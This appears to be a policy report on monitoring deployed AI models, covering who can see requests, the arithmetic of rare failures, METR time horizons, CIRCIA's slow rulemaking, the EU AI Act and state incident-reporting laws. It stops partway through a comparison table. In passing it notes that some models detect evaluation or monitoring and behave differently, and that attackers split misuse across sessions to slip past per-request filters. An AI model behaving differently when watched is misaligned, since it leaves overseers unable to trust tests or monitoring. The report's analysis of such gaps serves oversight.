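# Monitoring Deployed AI Models While Policy Lags Behind AI Development

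## What it means to monitor a deployed AI model

A deployed AI model is one that people or other software use for real work, rather than one its developer is still training or testing. Post-deployment monitoring means measuring, after a model's release, how it behaves, how people use it and how it affects them. Methods include counting requests, reading samples of conversations, collecting accident reports and surveying businesses. The idea is familiar from other products. Stein and Dunlop (2024) point out in *Safe beyond sale* that the US Food and Drug Administration keeps watching a drug's effects on the population after it reaches the market.

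Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, and developers replace them quickly. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list of the developer's models that need extra safeguards, shows Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in August and Fable 5.2 in November. Laws take years, and scholars call this mismatch the pacing problem. Monitoring appeals partly because it can start before a full set of rules exists.

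It can be unclear when a model counts as "deployed". A developer's own engineers may use a model every day before any customer can. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), customers normally reach a model through metered, logged access with limited permissions, whereas staff may be able to rewrite its instructions and change the tools it can use. Monitoring designed around customers can therefore miss internal use, and it does not cover training or testing.

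### One request and who can see it

Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company pastes a claimant's letter into a tool that summarizes documents. The software firm that built the tool is the application provider. Its code adds instructions to the letter, perhaps attaches the insurer's policy wording, and sends everything to the host, the company whose servers run the model. In this example, the host is Amazon Web Services (AWS), through its Bedrock service, and the model is Claude Fable 5.2, whose developer is Anthropic. The summary returns by the same route, and the handler decides whether to pay the claim.

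The application provider probably sees the most. It knows which account sent the request, the tool's purpose, the letter's contents and the model's answer, and it may also know whether the handler accepted the summary or rewrote it. AWS receives the input and output text, plus a count of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Every request produces such a usage record. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern models while they run, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, AWS and Google all produce these records at scale.

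Anthropic, which made the model, sees none of the text in this set-up. According to AWS's customer guide *Data retention*, AWS keeps prompts and answers for Fable 5.2 for up to 30 days and may review them, but the developer does not receive them. AWS also copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot open. The claimant sees only a decision and may never learn that a model was involved, and a government sees nothing unless somebody reports to it.

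Small changes to the set-up affect who holds the evidence and whether any exists. If the software firm had chosen Claude Opus 4.8, AWS would ordinarily have stored nothing. If the firm had bought Fable 5.2 directly from Anthropic, the developer would also have been the host, and by default would have kept the text for at least 30 days. For ChatGPT, OpenAI is developer, host and application provider. For businesses that build on its models, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, but approved customers can have their content excluded and are then responsible for their own users' conduct. If the model calls an outside service during a task, that service's retention rules apply to whatever it receives. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, may be hosted on the user's own machine.

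Retention matters because some misuse is visible only across many requests. An attacker can split a job into innocent-looking pieces across several sessions and accounts, and a filter that judges each request alone may pass every piece. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives this as Anthropic's reason for introducing 30-day retention with Fable 5, and *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the same weakness in OpenAI's older checks. Regulated businesses found the retention rule hard to accept. By September 2026 Anthropic had announced an alternative in which the monitoring data can be kept in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated systems search the data for suspicious patterns and send their flags to the customer's own staff, with no human review at Anthropic required. Contracts determine who holds the data, and firms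 can rewrite them in a few months, so a law drafted in June 2026 that ordered developers to hand over stored prompts would have missed every customer who later moved to this arrangement.

### Three kinds of information

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, sorted the evidence by its content and by who usually holds it.

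*Integration and model usage information* covers which application providers build on models, in which industries and regions, and how heavily the models are used. Hosts hold most of this information. In the insurance example, AWS could in principle count the requests that come from insurance software. Outsiders have less precise sources, such as the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses' AI use.

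*Application usage information* describes what people do with a finished product. It includes the tasks they use it for, their feedback and logs of what the system did. Application providers hold most of this information.

*Impact and incident information* covers consequences such as accidents, near-misses, lost jobs and unfair decisions. The firms in the supply chain may not have it. For example, the insurer may know that it refused a claim, but only the claimant knows that the summary left out the decisive paragraph.

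The paper's main argument is that these kinds of information are much more useful when combined. For example, recruiters use language models to screen CVs, and tests have found that a model may rank applicants differently by name. Integration data would show how many employers depend on the same model, usage data would show whether recruiters follow its rankings, and impact data would show who fails to get interviews. A biased model is a small problem if recruiters routinely overrule it, but one built into the software of hundreds of employers could shut the same people out of jobs at all of them. No single employer's records would reveal the pattern.

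Stein and colleagues acknowledge that joining data carries risks. Users put private matters into prompts, competitors can spot opportunities in usage data by sector, and attackers can learn from published details of misuse. Stein and Dunlop go further and warn that government scanning of people's conversations with AI limits political freedom, especially where politics is turning authoritarian. That objection applies much more strongly to access to the conversations themselves than to totals by industry or region, which make up most of the figures that Stein and colleagues suggest governments request.

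*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still uses this classification, and the obstacles look similar too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists privacy, weak infrastructure for sharing findings, and a lack of tools for turning usage data into knowledge of impacts. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) observes that existing rules and standards mostly place the duty to monitor on the organizations that develop, provide or deploy a system, each using the operational data it can access. This leaves no single firm responsible for combining what they all find, which is the main reason to expect governments to have a role.

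### Six categories and an immature field

The most thorough official survey of monitoring practice comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing and standards body within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. It reports more than 250 attendees, although its figures for the three workshops add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted remarks from the workshops and excerpts from the papers by theme, and arrived at six categories of monitoring.

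| Category | Question | A difficulty that Rao and colleagues recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Correct answers to compare against are often late, costly or missing |
| Operational | Does it keep up a consistent service? | Logs lie scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Are its outputs good, and is it transparent to people? | Firms know little about who the users are, such as children or doctors |
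| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | A system may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and guidelines? | Many organizations do not track breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Harm spread over thousands of people may be invisible in any single case |

The categories describe what to measure, whereas Stein and colleagues describe who has the data, so a measure can be classified under both schemes. The schemes differ somewhat in scope because Rao and colleagues covered only the AI system and the components it interacts with directly. They left out measures of how widely AI is spreading through the economy, which are a large part of integration information.

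The paper's main finding is that best practices, validated methods and even shared terms are still "nascent". One participant complained, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others did not know where to report a model's bad behavior, as opposed to an ordinary security hole, and the public databases of AI incidents each apply their own criteria. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, while the reverse was true of security. The paper suggests that research on how people and AI systems interact may lag behind what practitioners want to know.

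This is a survey of opinion. Its quotations come from notes rather than recordings, two of the workshops were by invitation, and the literature search stopped in June 2025, before developers built the retention schemes described above. Those schemes give firms better tools for catching misuse, but they do not give outsiders a common standard for comparing one firm's monitoring with another's.

### Why tests before release miss rare failures

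Developers test models before release, and it is reasonable to ask why that is not enough. Part of the answer is arithmetic. Suppose a model fails in some dangerous way with probability p on each request, independently of all other requests. The chance that n test requests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once needs that number to be no more than 0.05, which gives

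n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

A tester needs about 300,000 tests to be reasonably sure of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests. A test set of 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of catching it. If people use the model 100 million times a day, the failure can be expected to occur about 1,000 times a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the formula behind this estimate, the number of requests times the failure probability, as a first approximation.

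The same rule also gives the highest failure rate consistent with a run of clean tests. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that after n operations without a given complication, its risk could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. A model that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could therefore still fail 3 times in 10,000, or 30,000 times a day at the volume above. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluation sets at only hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions daily.

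Testers can improve on random sampling by picking inputs likely to cause trouble, or by estimating how close each test came to a failure and extrapolating. Jones and colleagues extrapolated from the probability that each query would draw out a harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But this method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same mix. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains that the forecast tends to be too low when real use contains a rare kind of input that the tests lacked. Replaying samples of past traffic through a new model has a similar limit, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), because it can find failures only on the sampled traffic, and the model's new abilities may create others.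 Rao and colleagues add that some models have detected when they were under evaluation, and if a model behaves differently under test, running more of the same tests will not show how it behaves in real use.

Failures in use may still go unnoticed. Someone reading 10,000 randomly chosen conversations a day would find the one-in-100,000 failure about once every ten days, while 1,000 such failures occurred every day. Monitoring at this scale requires automated filters to narrow the search, or reports from people affected by the failures.

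### The early case for government measurement

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, then at the University of Cambridge and Anthropic respectively, argued that governments should measure AI continuously. They distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats a measurement over time to detect changes. As an example to build on, they used NIST's 2019 test of more than a hundred facial recognition systems, which found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. NIST ran the test as a periodic audit, but Whittlestone and Clark wanted a constant stream of such results because firms keep updating their systems, and one that passes one year may fail the next.

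They predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would exploit the lack of measurement to deploy systems that harm third parties. The knowledge gap between industry and the state would widen, so deployments would surprise policymakers, who would respond with hurried, ill-informed laws. Private interests would also fund measurement schemes that served commercial ends. These predictions are hard to judge because they have no dates or thresholds. The retention systems of 2026 partly fit the last one, because firms designed them to enforce their own usage policies and no public body set what they look for.

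Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to have only the company information that an ordinary customer could obtain, and this part of their proposal has dated. Such access is enough to monitor facial recognition, which anyone with the right photographs can test from outside, but not misuse spread over many accounts, where the evidence is in the logs of a host or an application provider. Their practical warning holds up better, that a government could easily fund a measurement office whose output never reaches the officials making decisions. To avoid this, they advised starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a policy need that a particular part of government already had.

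### Four tests of whether a proposal is implementable

A monitoring proposal is implementable if it could produce data within months using existing techniques and existing legal powers, or a narrow extension of those powers. It must meet four criteria.

Monitoring requires either an authority with the legal power to demand data or firms willing to provide it. Stein and colleagues cite the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the Office for National Statistics require businesses to submit specific data. Voluntary agreements are quicker to arrange, but they depend on goodwill and may yield the most data from the firms most willing to share it.

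For a monitoring technique to count as available, somebody should already be running it on real traffic. Counting tokens easily meets this standard, but reliably detecting a model that hides its aims does not.

Monitoring requires computing and staff time from the firm and analysts from the agency, and it reduces users' privacy. Participants in the NIST workshops said that organizations may skip monitoring because of its expense, and Rao and colleagues found that both firms and federal agencies lack people qualified to do it.

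*Time to first data* is the time from the decision to proceed until the first usable figures arrive, including any time spent on paperwork. One workshop participant described waiting months for approval of studies that were formally exempt from human-subjects rules.

A government could ask hosts to report total tokens each month by customers' industry. The technique exists, and the added cost should be modest because firms already keep the counts for billing, though someone would have to classify the customers. The first figures could arrive within a few months. The likely obstacle is legal authority. Stein and Dunlop wrote in 2024 that governments were not yet empowered to obtain this kind of information. By contrast, a legislature could require firms to detect every deceptive model, but no firm would know how to comply.

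## How long rules take and how much AI changes meanwhile

Months are an adequate measure of how long a law takes, but AI progress has no equally obvious unit. The most widely used is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task.

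### How METR computes a time horizon

METR starts with self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity whose results a computer can score. It pays professionals in those fields to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Where it has no reliable human times, it relies on estimates. A model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t is

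P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, because the formula gives exactly one half when t = h. The point where the same curve passes 80% is the 80% time horizon, which is always shorter.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, and that agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. A model with a two-hour horizon is more likely to succeed on some two-hour tasks than others, rather than having even odds on each. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Task lengths are based on how long people new to the project take, so an employee who already knows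 the code might need far less time.

Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so their growth can be summarized by a doubling time. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, which it rounds to seven months. The doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, and 89 days for models since 2024. The older set of tasks had given 165 days for the period since 2023, so the estimate depends noticeably on which tasks METR includes.

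### How far to trust the measurement

Any single model's time horizon is much less certain than the growth rate. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left too few failures to establish an upper limit. Human data on the longest tasks is also limited, as METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

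The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating the times humans took on the tasks as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is reassuring for anyone who needs only the growth rate. However, the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

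METR has also had trouble keeping up with the newest models. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models continued to improve exponentially on some work that a computer can check, but they lagged on work that needs judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. So METR can still tell that new models are better, but a single number describes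 them less well than it did in 2025.

Critics doubt that the number ever described real work. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and the sample of human testers is small and biased. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the chart with internal data from Google and OpenAI. At 80% reliability, models could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while estimates calibrated on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for tasks that may have been ambiguous or impossible.

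OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that take four to eight. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. At that modest level of reliability, the length of task they could manage more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's long-run rate. Naam finds much slower growth at 80% reliability, so how fast AI seems to improve may depend on how often the work has to be right.

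There is some evidence that progress has sped up further. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, which METR's public chart does not cover. Scores on Anthropic's own capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

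Release dates are easier to observe, though they don't measure how much each model improved. Anthropic's three Fable releases of 2026 came two or three months apart. METR published horizons for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 within about nine weeks in early 2026, and OpenAI has since reached GPT-6.2. The pace inside Anthropic was faster still, with three training runs of unreleased models finishing between July and October. METR skips some models because each evaluation takes at least a week or two. After its May update, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as having no horizon measurement.

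### From months to doublings

Dividing one speed by the other gives a rough measure of the pacing problem:

number of doublings = length of the policy process / doubling time

The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) would require hospitals and power companies to report cyberattacks to the government quickly, much as several AI proposals would require developers to report when something goes wrong. President Biden signed the Act in March 2022, but the detailed rule was still not final in November 2026, 56 months later.

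If the length of task that a model can complete doubles every seven months, it doubles 8 times in 56 months, a 256-fold increase. If it doubles every 4.3 months, it doubles 13 times, an increase of about 8,000-fold. METR's confidence interval for the faster rate gives a range of 11 to 16 doublings.

Eight doublings is probably too low for these years. By Lee's figures, the model behind the original ChatGPT of November 2022 could complete tasks of about 30 seconds, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours in February 2026. That is between 10 and 11 doublings in 39 months, and even five hours, the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, would mean nine. The estimate of thirteen is also questionable, because it uses a rate measured from 2023 onward for a period that began in 2022, and because it runs past the point where METR's measurements were reliable.

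Neither figure measures risk. A model that completes tasks 8,000 times as long is not 8,000 times as dangerous, because harm also depends on who can use it, what safeguards are in place and how well its targets can defend themselves. The doublings also are not equal steps in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

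The number of doublings is more useful as a warning about a rule's technical assumptions. A legal category based on how developers build models or how much computation they use may be obsolete several doublings later, but a duty to report that attackers have shut down a hospital's network does not go out of date when models improve.

### CIRCIA, stage by stage

Congress passed CIRCIA after a 2021 ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline, a major US fuel pipeline. The law requires reports of serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and of ransom payments within 24. It left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a different body from CAISI), which sets them through rulemaking, the process of turning a statute into detailed, binding requirements. Companies have no duty to report until CISA's rule takes effect.

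| Stage | Date | Months after enactment | Doublings at 4.3 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| President signs the law | March 2022 | 0 | 0 |
| CISA requests information from the public | September 2022 | 6 | 1 |
| CISA publishes a draft rule | April 2024 | 25 | 6 |
| CISA misses the legal deadline for a final rule | October 2025 | 43 | 10 |
| CISA holds town hall meetings | June 2026 | 51 | 12 |
| Final draft goes to the White House | October 2026 | 55 | 13 |
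| White House review continues | November 2026 | 56 | 13 |

Most of this time was in the original plan. The statute gave CISA 24 months to publish a draft and another 18 to finish the rule, so the deadline was October 2025. The overrun so far accounts for 13 of the 56 months. Even if CISA had met every deadline, ten doublings would have passed at the faster rate.

Much of the overrun comes from the draft's scope. It covered most organizations above small-business size in 16 sectors, plus some smaller ones, such as certain hospitals. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) estimates that this includes about 316,000 organizations, each of which had a reason to comment. Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* adds that critics found the definition of a reportable incident ambiguous, and that the draft conflicted with dozens of existing sector-specific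 reporting rules. For example, about 72,000 defense contractors already report cyber incidents to the Department of Defense. CISA has promised agreements with other agencies so that companies don't have to report twice, but has given few details.

Politics and inexperience added to the delay. The Trump administration stalled the rule in 2025 to gather more comments. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, welcomed the delay and called the draft "not good", while other lawmakers pressed CISA to hurry. CISA had also never written a regulation before. Since its creation in 2018, it had relied mainly on voluntary cooperation with companies.

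CISA next aimed for May 2026, citing the volume of comments and its wish to simplify the requirements. It planned town hall meetings for March and April but had to postpone them because its parent department ran out of appropriated money. Hunton (2026), a law firm, reports that more than 1,200 people took part in the meetings, which were held in June. By then CISA had missed its May target, and it later missed another in September.

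The rule reached the White House's regulatory review office on 1 October. That office often clears final drafts within a few weeks, according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, from the law firm Wiley, but companies can still seek meetings during the review to press their objections. The rule was still pending on 11 November (MeriTalk, 2026). Companies will not have to start reporting as soon as it is published. National Law Review (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027, so the first compulsory report would arrive almost five years after Congress asked for it.

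In the meantime, CISA improved its data much more quickly by updating its existing incident form, which needed no rulemaking. The new version, released on 9 November 2026, uses a standard vocabulary for attackers' methods so that analysts can spot connections between reports. Federal civilian agencies already have to report, and other organizations may do so voluntarily, but the new form gives CISA no power to make companies report. The US road-safety regulator did compel reports quickly, through an order on automated-car crashes that also needed no rulemaking.

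### Bills in Congress and the EU AI Act

CIRCIA's 56 months count only the time after the law was enacted. A new AI law must first pass a legislature, which can be slow in the United States even when both parties support the idea. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It ranged from research funding to school curricula to safety rules for the largest models, so as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees.

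The sponsors split their AI legislation into 11 bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the House Science Committee approved its share in July, but that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act, which would make developers of frontier models report safety incidents, went to a different committee and was still waiting for a hearing. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", hoped to hold that hearing in November and recombine the bills for a floor vote in December.

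Six months from a draft to a House vote would be quick, but still long enough for about one and a half doublings at the faster rate. The bill would then go to the Senate and the president, and possibly to an agency for rulemaking. Its most disputed provision would block, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models. The federal law would override frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, which remain in force until it takes effect.

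The European Union's AI Act illustrates a different problem, that the technology can change while a law is being drafted. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Tekla Emborg points out in *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the proposal did not define general-purpose AI because it dealt with systems built for specific purposes. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and negotiators were still arguing over how to treat such models in the weeks before they reached a deal in December 2023.

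The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later, 52 months after the proposal. Most rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards companies were meant to follow were not ready. A 16-month delay allows time for a little over two doublings at the slower rate and almost four at the faster one.

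### Why law falls behind

This bind is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after the British academic David Collingridge, who described it long before chatbots existed. Early in a technology's life, governments can control it easily but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, it has become part of the economy and is hard to control. Margan explains in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* that regulators usually respond by waiting until a technology matures, which worked tolerably well when machines took decades to spread. The EU faced both halves of the dilemma within three years. In 2021 it could have written rules for general-purpose models against little opposition, but it did not foresee the need. By 2023 the need was obvious, and companies were lobbying to keep their models out of the AI Act.

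In 2011, the American legal scholar Gary Marchant gave two causes for the pacing problem. Laws tend to be written as if technology stands still, and the institutions that could update them have become slower. CIRCIA's delays are a good example of the second cause, since they had almost nothing to do with AI.

*Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), by the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, distinguishes four problems that technological change can create for law. A new activity may need its own rule, it may be unclear how an old rule applies, the old rule may cover too much or too little, or the reason for it may have disappeared. The EU's 2021 proposal covered too little. A faster legislature could have corrected that sooner, but speed alone would not have enabled it to predict what the next model would look like.

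Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, argues that the EU has repeatedly made this mistake. The Act first regulated deployed systems, before general-purpose models became dominant. Negotiators then added a threshold based on training computation, before developers began getting better results by letting models compute for longer while answering. Leicht concludes that nobody yet knows enough to regulate advanced AI comprehensively. He makes an exception for measures that do not depend on a particular technique, such as reporting requirements, whistleblower protection and outside testing. He considers these worthwhile but much too small for the problem, and thinks politicians will be reluctant to champion them for that reason.

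Leicht's exception matters for monitoring because an incident report can describe what happened regardless of the model's size or training method. Reporting would still need a definition of "incident", and the CIRCIA draft shows how much argument such a definition can cause.

### Should governments try to close the gap?

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute thinks they should often leave it open. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, borrows the idea of a real option from finance, where it means the right, without the obligation, to make an investment later. A company that builds a factory today gives up the chance to build a better one after learning more about the market. In the same way, a government that regulates today gives up some freedom to regulate better tomorrow. Put roughly, waiting is worthwhile when

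expected cost of a badly aimed rule > expected harm during the wait

The argument for waiting is sound within limits, and the history of the EU AI Act supports it. But it assumes that the government learns something while it waits and can act promptly once it decides to. The holder of a stock option can exercise it in a day, but a government that waited until 2027 and then needed as long as CIRCIA has taken would receive its first compulsory reports around 2032, unless it had emergency powers. Slow procedures therefore reduce the value of the option to regulate later. Monitoring helps with the first assumption, because it supplies the information that makes waiting worthwhile. Rinehart comes close to saying this, remarking that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks.

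He also argues that the law is not nearly as far behind as it looks. He counts more than 500 AI-relevant regulations, standards and other governance documents at the US federal level, in addition to consumer protection law, product recalls and court cases on discrimination by algorithms. Many of these, though not all, are binding, and a person injured by a faulty AI product can sue without an AI statute. General law works much less well when nobody knows what happened. The insurance claimant in the earlier example might never learn that a model had summarized her letter, so she would have no reason to complain. A court is also unlikely to hear about an unreleased model's misbehavior inside a developer's offices unless an employee or an outside victim comes forward.

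Public comment on CIRCIA exposed conflicts with existing rules that would have burdened thousands of companies, which supports people who defend slow rulemaking as protection against mistakes. But companies raised the main objections, about scope, deadlines and overlap, fairly early, in response to the 2024 draft, and the delay continued for two more years. *Last Call for Public Comment* still listed those objections as open issues in October 2026, though CISA may have addressed them in the final text, which is not public.

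A legislature could also allow quicker corrections without giving up scrutiny. Emborg favored letting the European Commission revise the AI Act's list of high-risk uses itself, subject to a veto by Parliament or the member states. This would give up some democratic control for speed, though the veto limits the loss. Leicht considers laws that take effect only when AI reaches a set level of ability, but rejects them because the measurements are not good enough. Companies would be unsure when a vague trigger applied, while a precise one would tempt them to train for the test or hide what a model can do. METR's experience supports his doubts, since a law written in 2025 to take effect at a time horizon of 40 hours would have depended, by May 2026, on a number that METR could no longer measure reliably.

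The gap would also narrow if AI developed more slowly. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later called on all frontier developers to slow down voluntarily. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, and that President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. In November, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include outside testing, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

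If a wait like that added a full 90 days to every 131-day doubling, which is a generous assumption, the doubling time would rise to about 7.3 months. By the doublings formula, a process as long as CIRCIA's would still span almost eight doublings. Testers would gain valuable time with each model, but rulemaking would remain far too slow to keep up.

A slowdown also needs a measure of AI progress that competing developers accept. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. OpenAI published its own figures as a first step, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hoped the field could agree on common limits. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the proposal but pointed out that perplexity covers only the first phase of training and that scores from different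 developers are hard to compare. By this measure, GPT-5.2 was barely better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Over the same period, METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from about four minutes to about six hours, so a limit on perplexity alone would have missed most of the change.

Any agreed limit would have to cover unreleased models too, since these are the ones that help build their successors. Outsiders can learn little about them from release dates and public tests. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic show that outsiders can examine such models if the developer lets them in, but under that arrangement Anthropic also decided how much of the evidence the public could see.

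## Incident reporting laws: what must be reported, to whom and how fast

Incident reporting laws take some of that choice away from developers by requiring them to tell the government when certain things go wrong. These laws are new. In July 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found only two jurisdictions that required reporting for general-purpose AI, China and the European Union. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, and two bills before Congress would create a federal duty to report.

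### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation and pesticides, and broke the design of such a system into seven choices. The last column describes the three state laws in terms of those choices.

| Choice | Options | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from incidents, or holding companies to account | A mixture |
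| Who reports to whom | Companies, employees, users or victims, to a regulator or another body | Developers must report to a state agency, and members of the public may |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Mainly safety |
| Level of risk | Hazard, situation, near-miss or harm | Mainly harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory | Compulsory for frontier developers |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
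| Action afterwards | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Review, sharing within government, a yearly summary |

The four levels of risk are stages on the way to an accident. For example, a model's tendency to confuse two drugs with similar names is a hazard. It becomes a situation when a hospital installs the model. If the model then recommends the wrong drug, the result is a near-miss if a pharmacist notices and a harm event if a patient takes the drug and falls ill. Wei and Heim call only these last two stages incidents.

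They also warn that learning from incidents conflicts with holding people accountable for them, which is why few systems manage both. People report more freely when they do not expect punishment. The state laws fine developers for failing to report an incident, not for having one. However, they also fine large developers for breaking their own published safety frameworks, and an honest incident report could be evidence that they did. This gives a developer's lawyers a reason to interpret "incident" narrowly.

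### The laws compared

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's reporting rules, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), and those in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually known as SB 315, repeat whole paragraphs of the California statute, which is archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Both sets of rules take effect on 1 January 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm memo, notes that many of the Illinois duties begin only in 2028, but the section on incidents has no later starting date.

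The EU AI Act has two channels for reporting incidents. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, whose rules the European Commission proposed to postpone, and requires reports to national regulators. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models and requires their developers to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for the Article 55 reports.

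| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty applies from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 |
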